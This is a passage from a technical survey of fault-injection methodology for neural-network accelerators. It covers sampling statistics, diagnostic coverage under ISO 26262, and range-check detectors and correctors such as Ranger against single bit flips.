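In *Optimizing Large-Scale Fault Injection Experiments through Martingale Hypothesis* (2024), Hukerikar, Lotfi and colleagues propose using martingales for large fault-injection campaigns on safety-critical systems.

### One weight fault on 1,000 images is not 1,000 trials

The calculations above also require independent trials, a condition that is easy to break when injecting weight faults. Once a tool has corrupted a weight, running another image through the network takes little extra work, so a campaign can collect thousands of results from a handful of faults.

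Suppose a bit flip turns a weight of 0.5 into about 10^38. Almost every image will then produce enormous activations and trigger a range check. A thousand such alarms mostly repeat the same evidence that the check catches this flip. They provide almost no information about whether the check would catch a flip in another weight.

In the extreme case, all 299 harmful results in a campaign come from the same weight fault, and the detector flags all of them. This counts as only one successful trial when measuring recall across weight faults. A detector that caught only 5% of harmful weight faults would pass that trial one time in 20, so at 95% confidence the result supports a recall of more than 5%, not the 99% that 299 independent trials would support.

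Usually the results for one fault are similar but not identical. If m images share a fault, and ρ is the correlation between the results for any two of them, they contain about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two trials. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the 1,000 to about 91.

One remedy is to draw a new fault for every image. Another is to summarise each fault in a single result and count faults, as Ruospo and colleagues do when they class each weight fault as critical or not. Testing a fault on many images still shows how often it does harm, but doesn't increase the number of faults in the sample. Similarly, when each run contains many faults, the sample size is the number of runs. The Belle II study injected 1.44 million bit flips in about 38,000 runs and rightly calculates its margins from the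 number of runs.

### Sampling by layer and bit

A simple random sample puts most injections in the largest layers. Of the 16,625 injections the formula prescribes for ResNet-20, 27 land in the first layer and 40 in the last. The full sample is adequate for estimating an overall failure rate, but these counts are far too small for comparing layers.

Ruospo and colleagues therefore split the faults into groups, called strata, and apply the formula to each separately. The total rises to 307,650 injections with one group per layer, and to 4,885,760, more than a quarter of all possible faults, with one group per bit position in each layer.

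Much of that effort goes into bits that almost never matter, because setting p = 0.5 treats every group as the worst case. So they estimate p from the undamaged weights. For each bit position, they calculate how far a flip moves the weights on average, and convert this distance to a value of p between 0 and 0.5. The lowest mantissa bits get a p near 0 and so need few injections. The total falls to 207,837 injections, or 1.21% of all the faults, and they report that the exhaustive campaign confirmed the results.

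### TreeFI: sampling by value as well

The effect of a flip also depends on the value it hits, as the earlier examples of 0.5 and 4.0 showed. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this to reduce the number of injections further. Their method, published in September 2026, works on single bit flips in 32-bit floating-point weights and activations. For activations it goes like this:

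1. Run the network without faults on a set of images and make a histogram of the values in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit position, fit a regression tree, a standard method that splits a range of numbers wherever the quantity to be predicted changes sharply. Here that quantity is the size of the change that the flip makes to the value. The result is a set of intervals, about 15 at most.
3. Give each interval k a risk score r_k between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change within it. Up to this point, nobody has run the network with a fault.
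4. Allocate injections in proportion to W_k √(r_k(1 − r_k)), where W_k is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval. Common intervals get more injections, and so do those with a risk score near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.
5. Inject the faults, measure the share p_k that changes the top label in each interval, and add up W_k p_k to get the failure rate for that layer and bit.

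For weights, the histogram comes directly from the stored parameters.

The main test used ResNet8, a network small enough for an exhaustive activation campaign of 9.4 million injections. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections, and an earlier method that adapts its sample to the data needed 740,354, about 21 times as many. The running time fell from over seven hours to 28 minutes. TreeFI's estimates stayed within the intended margin of one percentage point and were closer to the exhaustive results than the earlier method's.

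The largest reduction, 72.1 times, was for activations in DeiT-Small, a transformer-based image classifier. TreeFI needed 24,254 injections, compared with 1,749,489 for the earlier method at the same margin of error and confidence level. No exhaustive campaign exists for a network of that size, so the evidence that the smaller sample is accurate comes from ResNet8 and from agreement with other sampling methods. On the smaller DeiT-Tiny, Bires and colleagues could run the earlier method on only the first three layers, which took 111 hours. TreeFI finished the whole network in under seven hours. The reduction for weights was smaller, between 6 and 18 times, because weights vary less than activations.

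The choice of risk score also somewhat affects TreeFI's accuracy. Of 88 settings Bires and colleagues tried on ResNet8, 28 exceeded the one-point margin, mostly because they concentrated the injections in too few intervals.

### Recall from an uneven sample

TreeFI estimates how often faults do harm, not how many of the harmful ones a detector catches. A recall study can use strata too, but it has to undo the uneven sampling at the end. Suppose an experimenter injects 1,000 faults into the top exponent bit and 1,000 into the other 31 bits together, with these invented results:

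| | Injected | Cause SDC | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1,000 | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Other 31 bits | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Adding up the rows gives 400 flagged out of 410, a recall of 98%. But if every bit is equally likely to flip, the second row represents 31 times as many faults as the first. Weighting both rows accordingly gives

(1 × 396 + 31 × 4) / (1 × 400 + 31 × 10) = 520 / 710,

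or 73%. This figure is also very uncertain, because nearly half of its denominator comes from ten observed faults.

A sample designed to measure failure rates can therefore measure recall poorly. A range check mainly misses corruptions that leave a value within normal bounds, and TreeFI would often give these low risk scores and so few injections. Someone testing a range check would probably want extra injections there, since that is where most of the misses should be. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* derives confidence limits for coverage estimated from strata and compares how conservative the methods are on two hypothetical systems.

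### From recall to diagnostic coverage

In the last example, the weights came from the assumption that every bit is equally likely to flip. Diagnostic coverage uses the rates at which hardware actually fails. If λ_i is the rate of dangerous failures in part i of the chip, and c_i is the share of them that the detector catches, then

diagnostic coverage = Σ λ_i c_i / Σ λ_i.

Suppose faults in the datapath, the circuits that do the arithmetic, cause dangerous failures at a rate of 1 FIT (one failure per billion hours). Faults in the buffers cause them at 9 FIT. The detector has a recall of 0.98 in the datapath and 0.60 in the buffers. The plain mean of the two recalls is 79%. The diagnostic coverage is

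(1 × 0.98 + 9 × 0.60) / (1 + 9) = 0.638,

or 64%. A perfect datapath detector would raise it only from 63.8% to 64%, because nearly all the missed failures come from the buffers.

Pooling the injections can give yet another number. If the campaign happened to produce 900 harmful faults in the datapath and 100 in the buffers, the detector would flag 942 of the 1,000, a recall of 94%. All three figures describe the same detector. (Li and colleagues' 2017 campaign, for instance, reported both an average recall and a reduction in FIT, and the two need not agree.)

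An injection experiment measures c_i but not λ_i. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993), Arlat, Costes and colleagues combined injection test results with a separate description of how faults occur. *A Novel ISO 26262-Compliant Test Bench to Assess the Diagnostic Coverage* (2022) states that its fault classifications can't directly produce the metrics required by the car-safety standard ISO 26262. The probabilities of the underlying causes have to come from the chip manufacturer's safety manual or the literature.

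Those rates can differ greatly. Saxena (2021), in *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, puts the raw rate of permanent faults in the hundreds of FIT and that of transient faults in the tens of thousands. A combined coverage figure weighted by these rates would depend almost entirely on transient faults. However, error-correcting codes handle many transient faults in memory before they do harm, and Saxena notes that these codes don't catch all permanent faults. The weights should therefore be the rates of dangerous failures that remain after masking and correction, which are harder to obtain than raw rates.

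### The targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 sorts safety requirements into Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Saxena lists coverage targets of 90% for ASIL B, 97% for C and 99% for D, for both permanent and transient faults. For the total rate of dangerous hardware failures, he lists limits of 100 FIT for B and C and 10 FIT for D.

The percentages apply to the single-point fault metric, which differs from diagnostic coverage. The metric is 1 minus the fraction of the safety-related hardware's total fault rate that comes from uncaught faults that can violate a safety goal on their own. Harmless faults count toward the total, so they raise the metric. The detector in the last example misses 3.62 of 10 FIT. If the same hardware also has 90 FIT of harmless faults, the metric is 1 − 3.62/100, or 96%. This is above the target for ASIL B, although the detector's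 diagnostic coverage is only 64%.

Authors don't always keep the two apart, or weight by failure rate. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues explain 90% diagnostic coverage as the detection of 90% of possible random faults. Their best detector caught 96.3% of 82 stuck-at faults on 41 signals of a small communication controller. That figure is numerically close to the ASIL C target, but it is hard to generalise because a safety tool selected the signals as critical. Even if the 82 faults had been a random sample from a larger design, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 99%.

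### When two tools classify the same fault differently

So far, every calculation has taken the classification of each fault for granted. Bhowmik, Babukutty and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Functional Safety EDA Framework for Accurate Diagnostic Coverage Estimation*, tested this at Delft University of Technology and the chip maker NXP. They gave the same faults to two commercial fault simulators, Cadence's XFS and Synopsys's VC Z01X. On two very simple circuits, the tools agreed completely. On a data buffer protected by an error-correcting code and duplicated control modules, they classified 422 identical stuck-at faults as follows:

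| | Cadence | Synopsys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, alarm | 119 | 74 |
| Wrong output, no alarm | 84 | 112 |
| Correct output, alarm | 77 | 94 |
| Neither, including faults classed as safe or uncontrollable | 142 | 142 |

Bhowmik and colleagues calculate diagnostic coverage as the number of faults with an alarm divided by the total number of faults in the first three rows. That gives 70% for the Cadence tool and 60% for the Synopsys tool. Their formula counts an alarm as a success even when the fault left the output correct. Recall, which uses only the first two rows, is 59% for Cadence and 40% for Synopsys.

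Most of the disagreement comes from how the tools treat a fault at the input of a module. Suppose one wire feeds both copies of a duplicated module. The Synopsys tool can keep a fault at one copy's input inside that copy, so the copies may disagree and raise an alarm. The Cadence tool also applies the fault to the shared wire, so both copies receive the same wrong value and comparing them doesn't detect the fault. This difference alone should give the Synopsys tool the higher figure, but its figure was lower, so other faults must have had the opposite effect. Bhowmik and colleagues don't regard the Cadence behaviour as technically wrong; the two tools simulate different physical defects under the same name.

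The ranking reversed when each tool used its full list of supported faults, including transient ones. The Cadence figure for the buffer was then 69% and the Synopsys figure 80%. Neither list is complete, because the Synopsys tool can't inject transient faults on inputs and intermediate wires, and the Cadence tool doesn't distinguish a fault at a port from one on the wire attached to it.

The largest test used AutoSoC, an open-source benchmark design for an automotive chip. Bhowmik and colleagues compare the results with the same thresholds of 90%, 97% and 99%, which they apply directly to diagnostic coverage:

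| | Faults injected | Diagnostic coverage | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 676,213 | 98.36% | ASIL C |
| Synopsys | 726,097 | 96.12% | ASIL B |
| Both combined, before reclassification | 885,839 | 95.88% | ASIL B |
| Both combined, after reclassification | 885,839 | 97.79% | ASIL C |

With this many faults, sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of more than two points, and injecting more faults with the same tool wouldn't close it. The last two rows differ only because the engineers reclassified some faults after the simulation, which neither tool allows by itself. This can be justified. For example, some transient faults hit signals that the test program had left in an unknown state, and closer analysis showed that they should count as detected. But the change moved the design across the ASIL C threshold, so anyone checking such a figure needs the fault list and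 the record of reclassified faults as well as the percentage.

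## Range checks on a simulated Eyeriss accelerator, 2017

In 2017, Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and NVIDIA were among the first to inject faults into modern image classifiers as an accelerator would run them. They also tested a range check with separate bounds for each layer, a design that many later studies copied. The check caught an average of 92.5% of the faults that caused silent data corruption (SDC), but that average covers only the half of the study's configurations in which harmful faults tend to produce very large values.

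### The simulated chip and the injected faults

The group had no register-transfer descriptions of real accelerators, so they modified Tiny-CNN, an open-source C++ simulator, and matched each line of its code to a hardware component. Corrupting a value at one of these lines represents a bit flip in the matching component. This method can corrupt individual products and partial sums, which ordinary tensor-level tools can't, but it doesn't simulate the chip's registers cycle by cycle.

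The researchers treated the datapath and the buffers separately. The datapath consists of multipliers and adders, with latches (small storage cells) between them. Its basic structure is the same in most accelerators, so they applied the datapath results to nine published designs. Buffers differ from chip to chip, so for these they chose Eyeriss, an MIT accelerator whose dimensions are public. They scaled it up to a more recent manufacturing process, increasing the number of processing elements from 168 to 1,344 and the global buffer from 98 KB to 784 KB. Each processing element also has three small memories of its own, for weights, inputs and partial sums.

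Each run had one flipped bit, and each latch or buffer component received 3,000 random faults. The campaign excluded the host processor, the main memory, the buses and the logic gates between latches. It also excluded the control logic, because the host does most of the scheduling. It did not test permanent faults.

Li and colleagues ran the four networks in six number formats. ConvNet has five layers and sorts small images into ten classes. AlexNet, CaffeNet and the 12-layer NiN are larger and have 1,000 classes each. The table gives datapath failure rates in FIT (failures per billion hours) for two of the networks.

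| Format | Largest value | AlexNet | ConvNet | Detector tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | about 10^308 | not given | not given | Yes, except on ConvNet |
| 32-bit floating point | about 10^38 | 0.02 | 1.76 | Yes, except on ConvNet |
| 16-bit floating point | 65,504 | 0.009 | 0.91 | Yes, except on ConvNet |
| 32-bit fixed point, 21 integer bits | about 2 million | 0.42 | 2.45 | Yes, except on ConvNet |
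| 32-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | about 32 | 0.002 | 1.73 | No |
| 16-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | about 32 | 0.002 | 0.84 | No |

### Four definitions of SDC

The campaign used four criteria for SDC, and later papers use the same names. SDC-1 is a changed top label, SDC-5 is a top label that was not in the fault-free top five, and SDC-10% and SDC-20% are changes of more than 10% and 20% in the top label's confidence score. NiN produces no confidence scores, so the last two don't apply to it.

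Li and colleagues define SDC-5 differently in the paper and in workshop slides about the campaign. In the paper, a fault counts as SDC-5 if the top-ranked class in the faulty run was outside the original top five. In the slides, it counts if the original top-ranked class drops out of the top five in the faulty run. Suppose a fault changes the ranking from "truck, bus, car" to "bird, truck, bus", and "bird" was originally in 40th place. This is SDC-5 according to the paper, but not according to the slides, because "truck" is still second.

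The rest of the study uses SDC-1, because the choice of measure hardly mattered for the three large networks. These networks have 1,000 classes, and a fault that changes the top-ranked class usually replaces it with one that had ranked far lower.

### Why the number format matters so much

In AlexNet, 7.19% of datapath faults caused SDC-1 when the network used fixed-point numbers with 21 integer bits, compared with 0.38% for 32-bit floating point. The lowest rate, for 32-bit fixed point with 5 integer bits, was about 240 times lower than the highest, or roughly 0.03%.

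The same bit can have very different values in two fixed-point formats. In CaffeNet, flipping bit 30 caused silent data corruption (SDC) 26.65% of the time with 21 integer bits and 0.22% with 5. Counting from 0, this bit is worth 2^20, or about a million, in the first format and 16 in the second. Floating point has a far larger range than either, but few of its bits can turn an ordinary number into an enormous one, whereas the format with 21 integer bits has eleven bits that are each worth 1,024 or more.

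Li and colleagues recommend a number format with just enough range for the network. This lowers the failure rate but makes a range check less useful, because the remaining harmful faults produce values that look normal.

Faults in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet rarely caused SDC, because both networks apply local response normalisation after each of those layers. This divides each activation by a number that grows with the size of that activation and its neighbours, so a huge corrupted value shrinks before it can spread. NiN and ConvNet have no such step, and their SDC rates were roughly the same across all convolutional layers. The protection may not carry over to networks such as ResNet-50, whose batch normalisation applies fixed constants during inference. Faults in the final, fully connected layers did more damage because every output there depends on every input.

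### Buffers fail far more often than the arithmetic

To turn SDC probabilities into failure rates, the campaign multiplies three numbers for each component: a raw fault rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, the component's size, and the share of its faults that cause SDC. The global buffer holds 784 KB, or 6.125 megabits, and 69.7% of the faults in it changed ConvNet's top label. This gives

20.49 × 6.125 × 0.697 = 87.5 FIT.

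For comparison, the limit that Li and colleagues cite from the car-safety standard ISO 26262 is 10 FIT for the whole chip.

The buffer figures all use 16-bit fixed-point numbers, the format Eyeriss computes with. In NiN, the weight memories contribute 3.9 FIT, nearly 1,000 times the datapath's 0.004 FIT. Buffers are larger than all the datapath latches together, and the chip reads each buffered value many times. A flipped bit in a stored weight therefore spoils every multiplication that uses it, while one in a latch spoils a single operation. The memories for inputs and partial sums contribute much less because they are small and the chip soon overwrites their contents.

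Some of the low buffer rates are based on very few harmful faults. The global buffer's SDC probability in NiN is 0.03%, which corresponds to one harmful fault in 3,000 injections. Several other entries are zero, but a true rate of about 0.1% could still produce no harmful faults in 3,000 injections.

ConvNet's 69.7% is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that only the integer bits of fixed-point numbers were vulnerable. The sign and integer bits make up 6 of the 16 bits in this format, so if the flips were spread evenly, only 37.5% of them would land there. In that case, flips in the fraction bits must often have changed ConvNet's answer too, and a range check can detect very few changes that small.

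### How the detector works

The detector needs one learning phase before deployment, in which the operator runs the network without faults on representative inputs and records the lowest and highest activation in each layer. The bounds are these values multiplied by 1.1, a margin meant to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. In AlexNet's last layer, the recorded range of −5.5 to 15.8 becomes −6.1 to 17.4. In the first layer, where normal values are much larger, the bounds are about −761 and 729.

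When the accelerator finishes a layer, it moves the results to its global buffer, where they stay while the next layer uses them. The host processor reads them there and compares them with the bounds asynchronously, so the accelerator doesn't wait for the check to finish. If a bit flips in the buffer after the host has checked it, the detector could only detect the effect on a later layer.

Li and colleagues call the overhead negligible in their slides, but the 2017 evaluation includes no measured running time. It also includes no false alarm rate for fault-free inferences, which the cushion is meant to keep low.

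Range checks depend on large errors being the harmful ones. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, 80% of the corrupted values that led to SDC lay outside the normal range, compared with 9.67% of the benign ones.

### Recall of 92.5% and a precision that needs translating

To evaluate the detector, Li and colleagues injected 3,000 faults for each combination of five hardware components, four number formats and three networks, for a total of 180,000. They report an average recall of 92.5% and an average precision of 90.21%. The paper's introduction instead gives 92.08% and 97.84%, "for selected DNNs and data types", and doesn't explain the difference.

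The precision figure uses the group's own formula, which divides benign alarms by all injected faults and subtracts the result from 1. These invented counts for 3,000 injections show what it can hide:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SDC-causing fault | 14 | 1 |
| Benign fault | 293 | 2,692 |

The recall is 14/15, or 93%. The campaign's formula gives a precision of 1 − 293/3,000, or 90%. The usual definition of precision gives 14/307, or less than 5%.

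These counts are fairly realistic. A precision of 90.21% by this formula means that benign faults set off alarms in 9.79% of all injections, or about 294 in 3,000. An SDC rate of 0.5% is slightly higher than the 0.38% for AlexNet's datapath in 32-bit floating point. Even at AlexNet's highest datapath rate, 7.19%, a detector that caught every SDC would have an ordinary precision of only about 42% if benign alarms were this common. A detector that never raised an alarm would also get a perfect score by this formula. The paper's two precision figures differ by eight points, but the lower one corresponds to more than four times as many benign alarms as the higher one.

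Li, Hari and colleagues looked back on the work in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025) and repeated the evaluation's figures. They omit the "1 minus" from the precision formula, presumably by mistake, since 90.2% would then be a very poor result.

The published error bars for recall are also doubtful. They range from 0.03% to 0.04%, and the paper describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals. At a recall of 92.5%, a margin of 0.04 percentage points would require a simple random sample of about 1.7 million harmful faults, but this evaluation injected only 180,000 faults of any kind. Margins of 3 to 4 percentage points would be plausible, so the values may be fractions mistakenly printed with a percent sign.

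### The same detector in two floating-point formats

With 32-bit floating point, the detector reduces the estimated failure rate of Eyeriss by 96%, from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT. With 16-bit floating point, the rate without the detector is lower, at 2.63 FIT, but the detector reduces it by only 70%, to 0.79 FIT.

These reductions weight each component by how often its faults cause failures, which the average recall doesn't do. The paper doesn't explain the gap between the formats, but their ranges suggest a reason. For example, if an activation in AlexNet's first layer is 2.0, flipping the second-highest exponent bit in 32-bit floating point turns it into about 4 × 10^19, which any range check would catch. In 16-bit floating point, the same flip gives 512, which is within the bounds of −761 to 729, and no other single bit flip can push 2.0 out of those bounds either.

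By the campaign's own estimate, the detector removes seven out of ten failures from a 16-bit chip, fewer than the nine out of ten a reader might expect from the average recall alone.

### The configurations left out

The detector evaluation covers 12 of the 24 combinations of four networks and six formats. Li and colleagues exclude ConvNet and the two formats with 5 integer bits, saying that faults there don't produce strong symptoms and that they don't expect the detector to achieve high coverage in those cases.

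The two formats can represent only values between about −32 and 32, and the simulator replaces any result outside that range with the nearest limit. In each of AlexNet's first six layers, the recorded range extends below −32 and above 32, so a check with those bounds could never raise an alarm there.

One of the excluded formats is the 16-bit fixed-point format that represents the real Eyeriss. The reductions of 96% and 70% therefore apply to a hypothetical Eyeriss that computes in floating point. They also leave out the study's worst case, ConvNet in 16-bit fixed point with a total of about 157 FIT, because both the network and the format are excluded.

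For these cases the group proposes hardening the most sensitive latches with extra circuitry. In the 16-bit fixed-point format, this could cut the failure rate of AlexNet's latches by a factor of 100 for about 25% more latch area. But it protects the datapath, and most of the failures come from the buffers. The group warns that error-correcting codes may add very high overhead to small buffers. It offers the range check as the low-overhead alternative, but doesn't expect it to work well in this format. This leaves the weight memories of the real Eyeriss without a tested low-overhead protection.

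The recall figure is therefore good evidence about single transient bit flips in the datapath and buffers of three 1,000-class image classifiers, using number formats with much more range than the networks need. The figure is an average over these cases, and recall for the 16-bit floating-point format was much lower.

### What later studies kept and what they corrected

In their work on FIdelity, a method that derives tensor faults from a chip's structure, He and colleagues kept the top-label criterion for classifiers. They applied the 10% and 20% tolerances to the quality scores of a translation network and an object detector. They found that 16-bit floating point usually led to higher failure rates than 8-bit or 16-bit integers, which fits the 2017 result on number formats.

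They rejected the fault model, however. They call it "highly inaccurate" to represent a datapath fault as one flipped bit in one software-visible value, or to assume that control faults hardly matter. In their simulations of NVIDIA's NVDLA accelerator, the global control registers contributed the most to the failure rate. A fault there could make a layer compute with the wrong dimensions and produce wrong activations of ordinary size. The 2017 recall provides no evidence of how many such faults a range check would catch.

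Two of the 2017 authors later built on the learned bounds in Ranger, which resets out-of-range values as well as detecting them. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) used such bounds with the ordinary definition of precision. For single bit flips in AlexNet's activations, in 32-bit floating point, it reports a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 99.4%. Values left the bounds in only 1.5% of runs, so a range check doesn't have to raise as many benign alarms as the 2017 figures imply. However, the faults were simpler than in the 2017 study, with bits flipped only in stored weights and finished layer outputs. *MPGemmFI* (2023) criticises the need to profile a network's data or retrain it before such checks can work, and proposes a method that requires neither.

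The finding about high-order bits also holds for much newer networks. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes flips of the top exponent bit in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that uses the 16-bit format BF16. With an average of about 1.5 flipped bits per trial, accuracy fell nearly to the level of random guessing in 10 of 100 trials. BF16 has as many exponent bits as 32-bit floating point, so its harmful flips should be the kind that a range check catches most easily.

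## A safety case built on activation bounds, 2021

When a range check raises an alarm, the system still has no usable answer. It can run the inference again, but a car may not have time. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) cites an estimate that a self-driving car has to classify each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. One pass of the object detector YOLOv5 takes 25.5 milliseconds, so a second pass would miss the deadline.

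If an activation exceeds the highest value recorded in fault-free runs, Ranger replaces it with that highest value and inference continues. The result is only approximately correct, but that is often good enough. In one example from the paper, a bit flip changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°.

### Correcting a fault instead of detecting it

For a corrector such as Ranger, the relevant measure is how many wrong answers remain, rather than recall. Chen and colleagues flipped single bits in the results of operations in eight networks, using 32-bit fixed-point numbers and ten inputs per network. In the six image classifiers, Ranger cut the share of faults that caused silent data corruption (SDC) from 14.92% to 0.44%, neutralising about 97% of the harmful faults.

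They also rebuilt the 2017 learned-bounds detector as well as they could. It had higher coverage than Ranger, at 99.5%, but its overhead was 74%, compared with about 0.5% for Ranger. False alarms do less harm in a corrector than in a detector, because lowering an unusually large but correct value to the bound rarely changes the answer. But unless the software also logs its corrections, nobody learns that the chip has a fault.

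Ranger also bounds the pooling, reshaping and concatenation steps that follow an activation function, because bounding only the activation functions can let large errors through. Suppose the first ReLU in a network has never produced a value above 10 and the second has never exceeded 1,000. If a fault in the max-pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026, a bound on the second ReLU lowers this only to 1,000, which is still far too high. Max-pooling can't produce a value larger than its inputs, so the first ReLU's bound of 10 also holds for the pooling output.

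A simpler idea is to replace ReLU with a function whose output is bounded. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that when bits were flipped in network parameters, networks with ReLU failed earliest and those with step functions held out longest. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, however, replacing ReLU with tanh, which is bounded, removed only about 32% of SDC, partly because a fault can strike after the tanh.

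Ranger worked less well on one of the two steering networks, where the SDC rate fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. A moderate error doesn't change a classifier's answer if the right label still scores highest, but it does change a steering angle. On a retrained version of this network, a tighter bound that cut off the top 0.1% of normal activations reduced the average SDC rate from 22.54% to 2.9%, but slightly increased the steering error in fault-free driving.

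### The safety argument and its assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with each claim tied to evidence and to stated assumptions. Geissler and colleagues, at Intel and the University of British Columbia, built a prototype of one in 2021 for image classifiers with activation bounds. Its top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors. Three further goals support it:

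- **Detect critical soft errors.** The evidence is that harmful faults nearly always push some activation out of bounds. A separate check looks for infinite and undefined values, which count as detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs).
- **Mitigate them.** Resetting the out-of-bounds activations makes wrong answers much rarer. For a DUE, the system reruns the inference or switches to a fallback.
- **Don't make the remaining errors more severe.** The evidence comes from a study of traffic-camera images.

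The argument also lists seven assumptions:

- The system runs pretrained classifiers on inputs that resemble the test dataset.
- A suitable separate dataset exists for setting the bounds.
- The end user defines what "sufficiently safe" means.
- Somebody can supply the probability of a soft error.
- The simulated weight and neuron faults represent real soft errors.
- The number format has eight exponent bits, as 32-bit floating point and BF16 do.
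- A fallback system or a rerun is available for errors that the bounds can't correct.

Most of these are ordinary conditions of use, but the experiments can't test the assumption that the simulated faults are realistic, and every percentage in the argument comes from those faults. Geissler and colleagues support this assumption by citing an earlier study in which bit flips in a layer's output were generally a good approximation. The assumption of eight exponent bits explains much of the detector's success.

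### A risk formula that slightly overstates the loss

For each type of fault, the argument calculates

P_loss = P_failure × [(1 − P_detection) + (1 − P_mitigation)].

P_failure is the probability that the soft error occurs, which no monitor can change. The total risk is the sum of P_loss × severity over all fault types.

Adding the two terms in brackets counts some failures twice. If P_mitigation is the chance of repairing a fault once the bounds have detected it, a fault is harmless only if both steps succeed. The exact factor is therefore

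1 − P_detection × P_mitigation.

With 99% detection and 95% mitigation, the published formula gives 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, while the exact factor is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595. The difference is always the product of the two failure probabilities, here 0.0005. It becomes large only when protection is poor. With 40% detection and 40% mitigation, the published formula gives 1.2, which can't be a probability.

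The paper adds a second overlap when it fills in the formula, because it uses the SDC rate that remains after mitigation as the chance of failed mitigation, and that rate already includes faults that never left the bounds. Both simplifications overstate the risk, so they are safe.

### Detection: recall between 98.9% and 100%

The detection experiment ran ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet in 32-bit floating point on 1,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes. Geissler and colleagues recorded the activation bounds using about 143,000 training images. The highest normal activation in each layer ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16.

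They then injected 10,000 faults, one per image, each in any of the 32 bits, and repeated the experiment ten times. A fault counted as SDC if it made the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly without the fault. The detector raised an alarm if any activation in the network left its bounds.

| | SDC rate | Recall | Precision | SDC from the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
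| ResNet-50, weight faults | 1.8% | 0.997 | 0.997 | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, weight faults | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| AlexNet, weight faults | 2.2% | 0.989 | 1.0 | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50, neuron faults | 1.3% | 1.0 | 0.980 | 96.1% |
| VGG-16, neuron faults | 1.6% | 1.0 | 0.820 | 39.7% |
| AlexNet, neuron faults | 1.3% | 0.994 | 0.913 | 24.5% |

At an SDC rate of 1.3%, 100,000 injections produce about 1,300 harmful faults. Flagging all of them supports a recall above 99.7% at 95% confidence.

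The evidence on false alarms when no fault is present is weaker. No activation left its bounds in fault-free test runs on 1,000 images, but that only shows that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 0.3% would still mean a false alarm about every 11 seconds.

### Why recall is so high

Nearly all the SDC from weight faults came from the top exponent bit, and no mantissa flip caused SDC in either type of experiment. Flipping the top exponent bit makes a typical weight enormous. For example, 0.01 is 1.28 × 2^−7, so its exponent field holds 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes the field to 248 and the weight to about 3 × 10^36. The next four bits are already 1, so flipping any of them makes the weight smaller. No other flip raises the weight above 0.16.

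One of the 32 possible bit flips in a weight produces an astronomical number, and the other 31 leave a value that the network can usually tolerate. Almost no flips produce values in between, so a range check can easily separate harmful faults from harmless ones. If the bounds were in the tens or hundreds, their exact values would barely matter for weight faults.

Activations vary more. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, most of the SDC from neuron faults came from the sign bit and the lower exponent bits. Recall stayed above 99%, but more harmless faults crossed the bounds, which lowered precision to 0.82 in VGG-16. The recall figures therefore depend on the number format and the single-flip fault model as much as on the detector. They are weak evidence that the detector would catch faults that replace an activation with a wrong value of ordinary size.

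### Ranger, Clipper and Backflip

Once an activation is out of bounds, the software has to put something else in its place. Geissler and colleagues compared several choices:

- **Ranger** uses the nearest bound.
- **Clipper** uses zero, an idea from Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*.
- **Backflip** guesses the original value from the size of the corrupted one. Anything more than 2^64 times the upper bound must come from a flip of the top exponent bit in a number below 2, so it becomes 0. Values between that limit and twice the bound become 2, and values just above the bound become the bound.

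Suppose the bound is 40 and a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38. Ranger returns 40, while Clipper and Backflip return 0. If a flip in a lower exponent bit turns 3 into 768, Ranger again returns 40, Clipper returns 0, and Backflip returns 2.

The table gives the remaining SDC rates in per cent, with one fault and then with ten faults per image.

| | No protection | Ranger | Clipper | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
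| ResNet-50, weight faults | 8.7 / 49.9 | 2.5 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| VGG-16, weight faults | 11.8 / 65.0 | 8.3 / 53.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| AlexNet, weight faults | 10.9 / 62.4 | 5.0 / 54.9 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.2 |
| ResNet-50, neuron faults | 4.7 / 37.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| VGG-16, neuron faults | 5.0 / 40.4 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| AlexNet, neuron faults | 3.8 / 31.9 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 |

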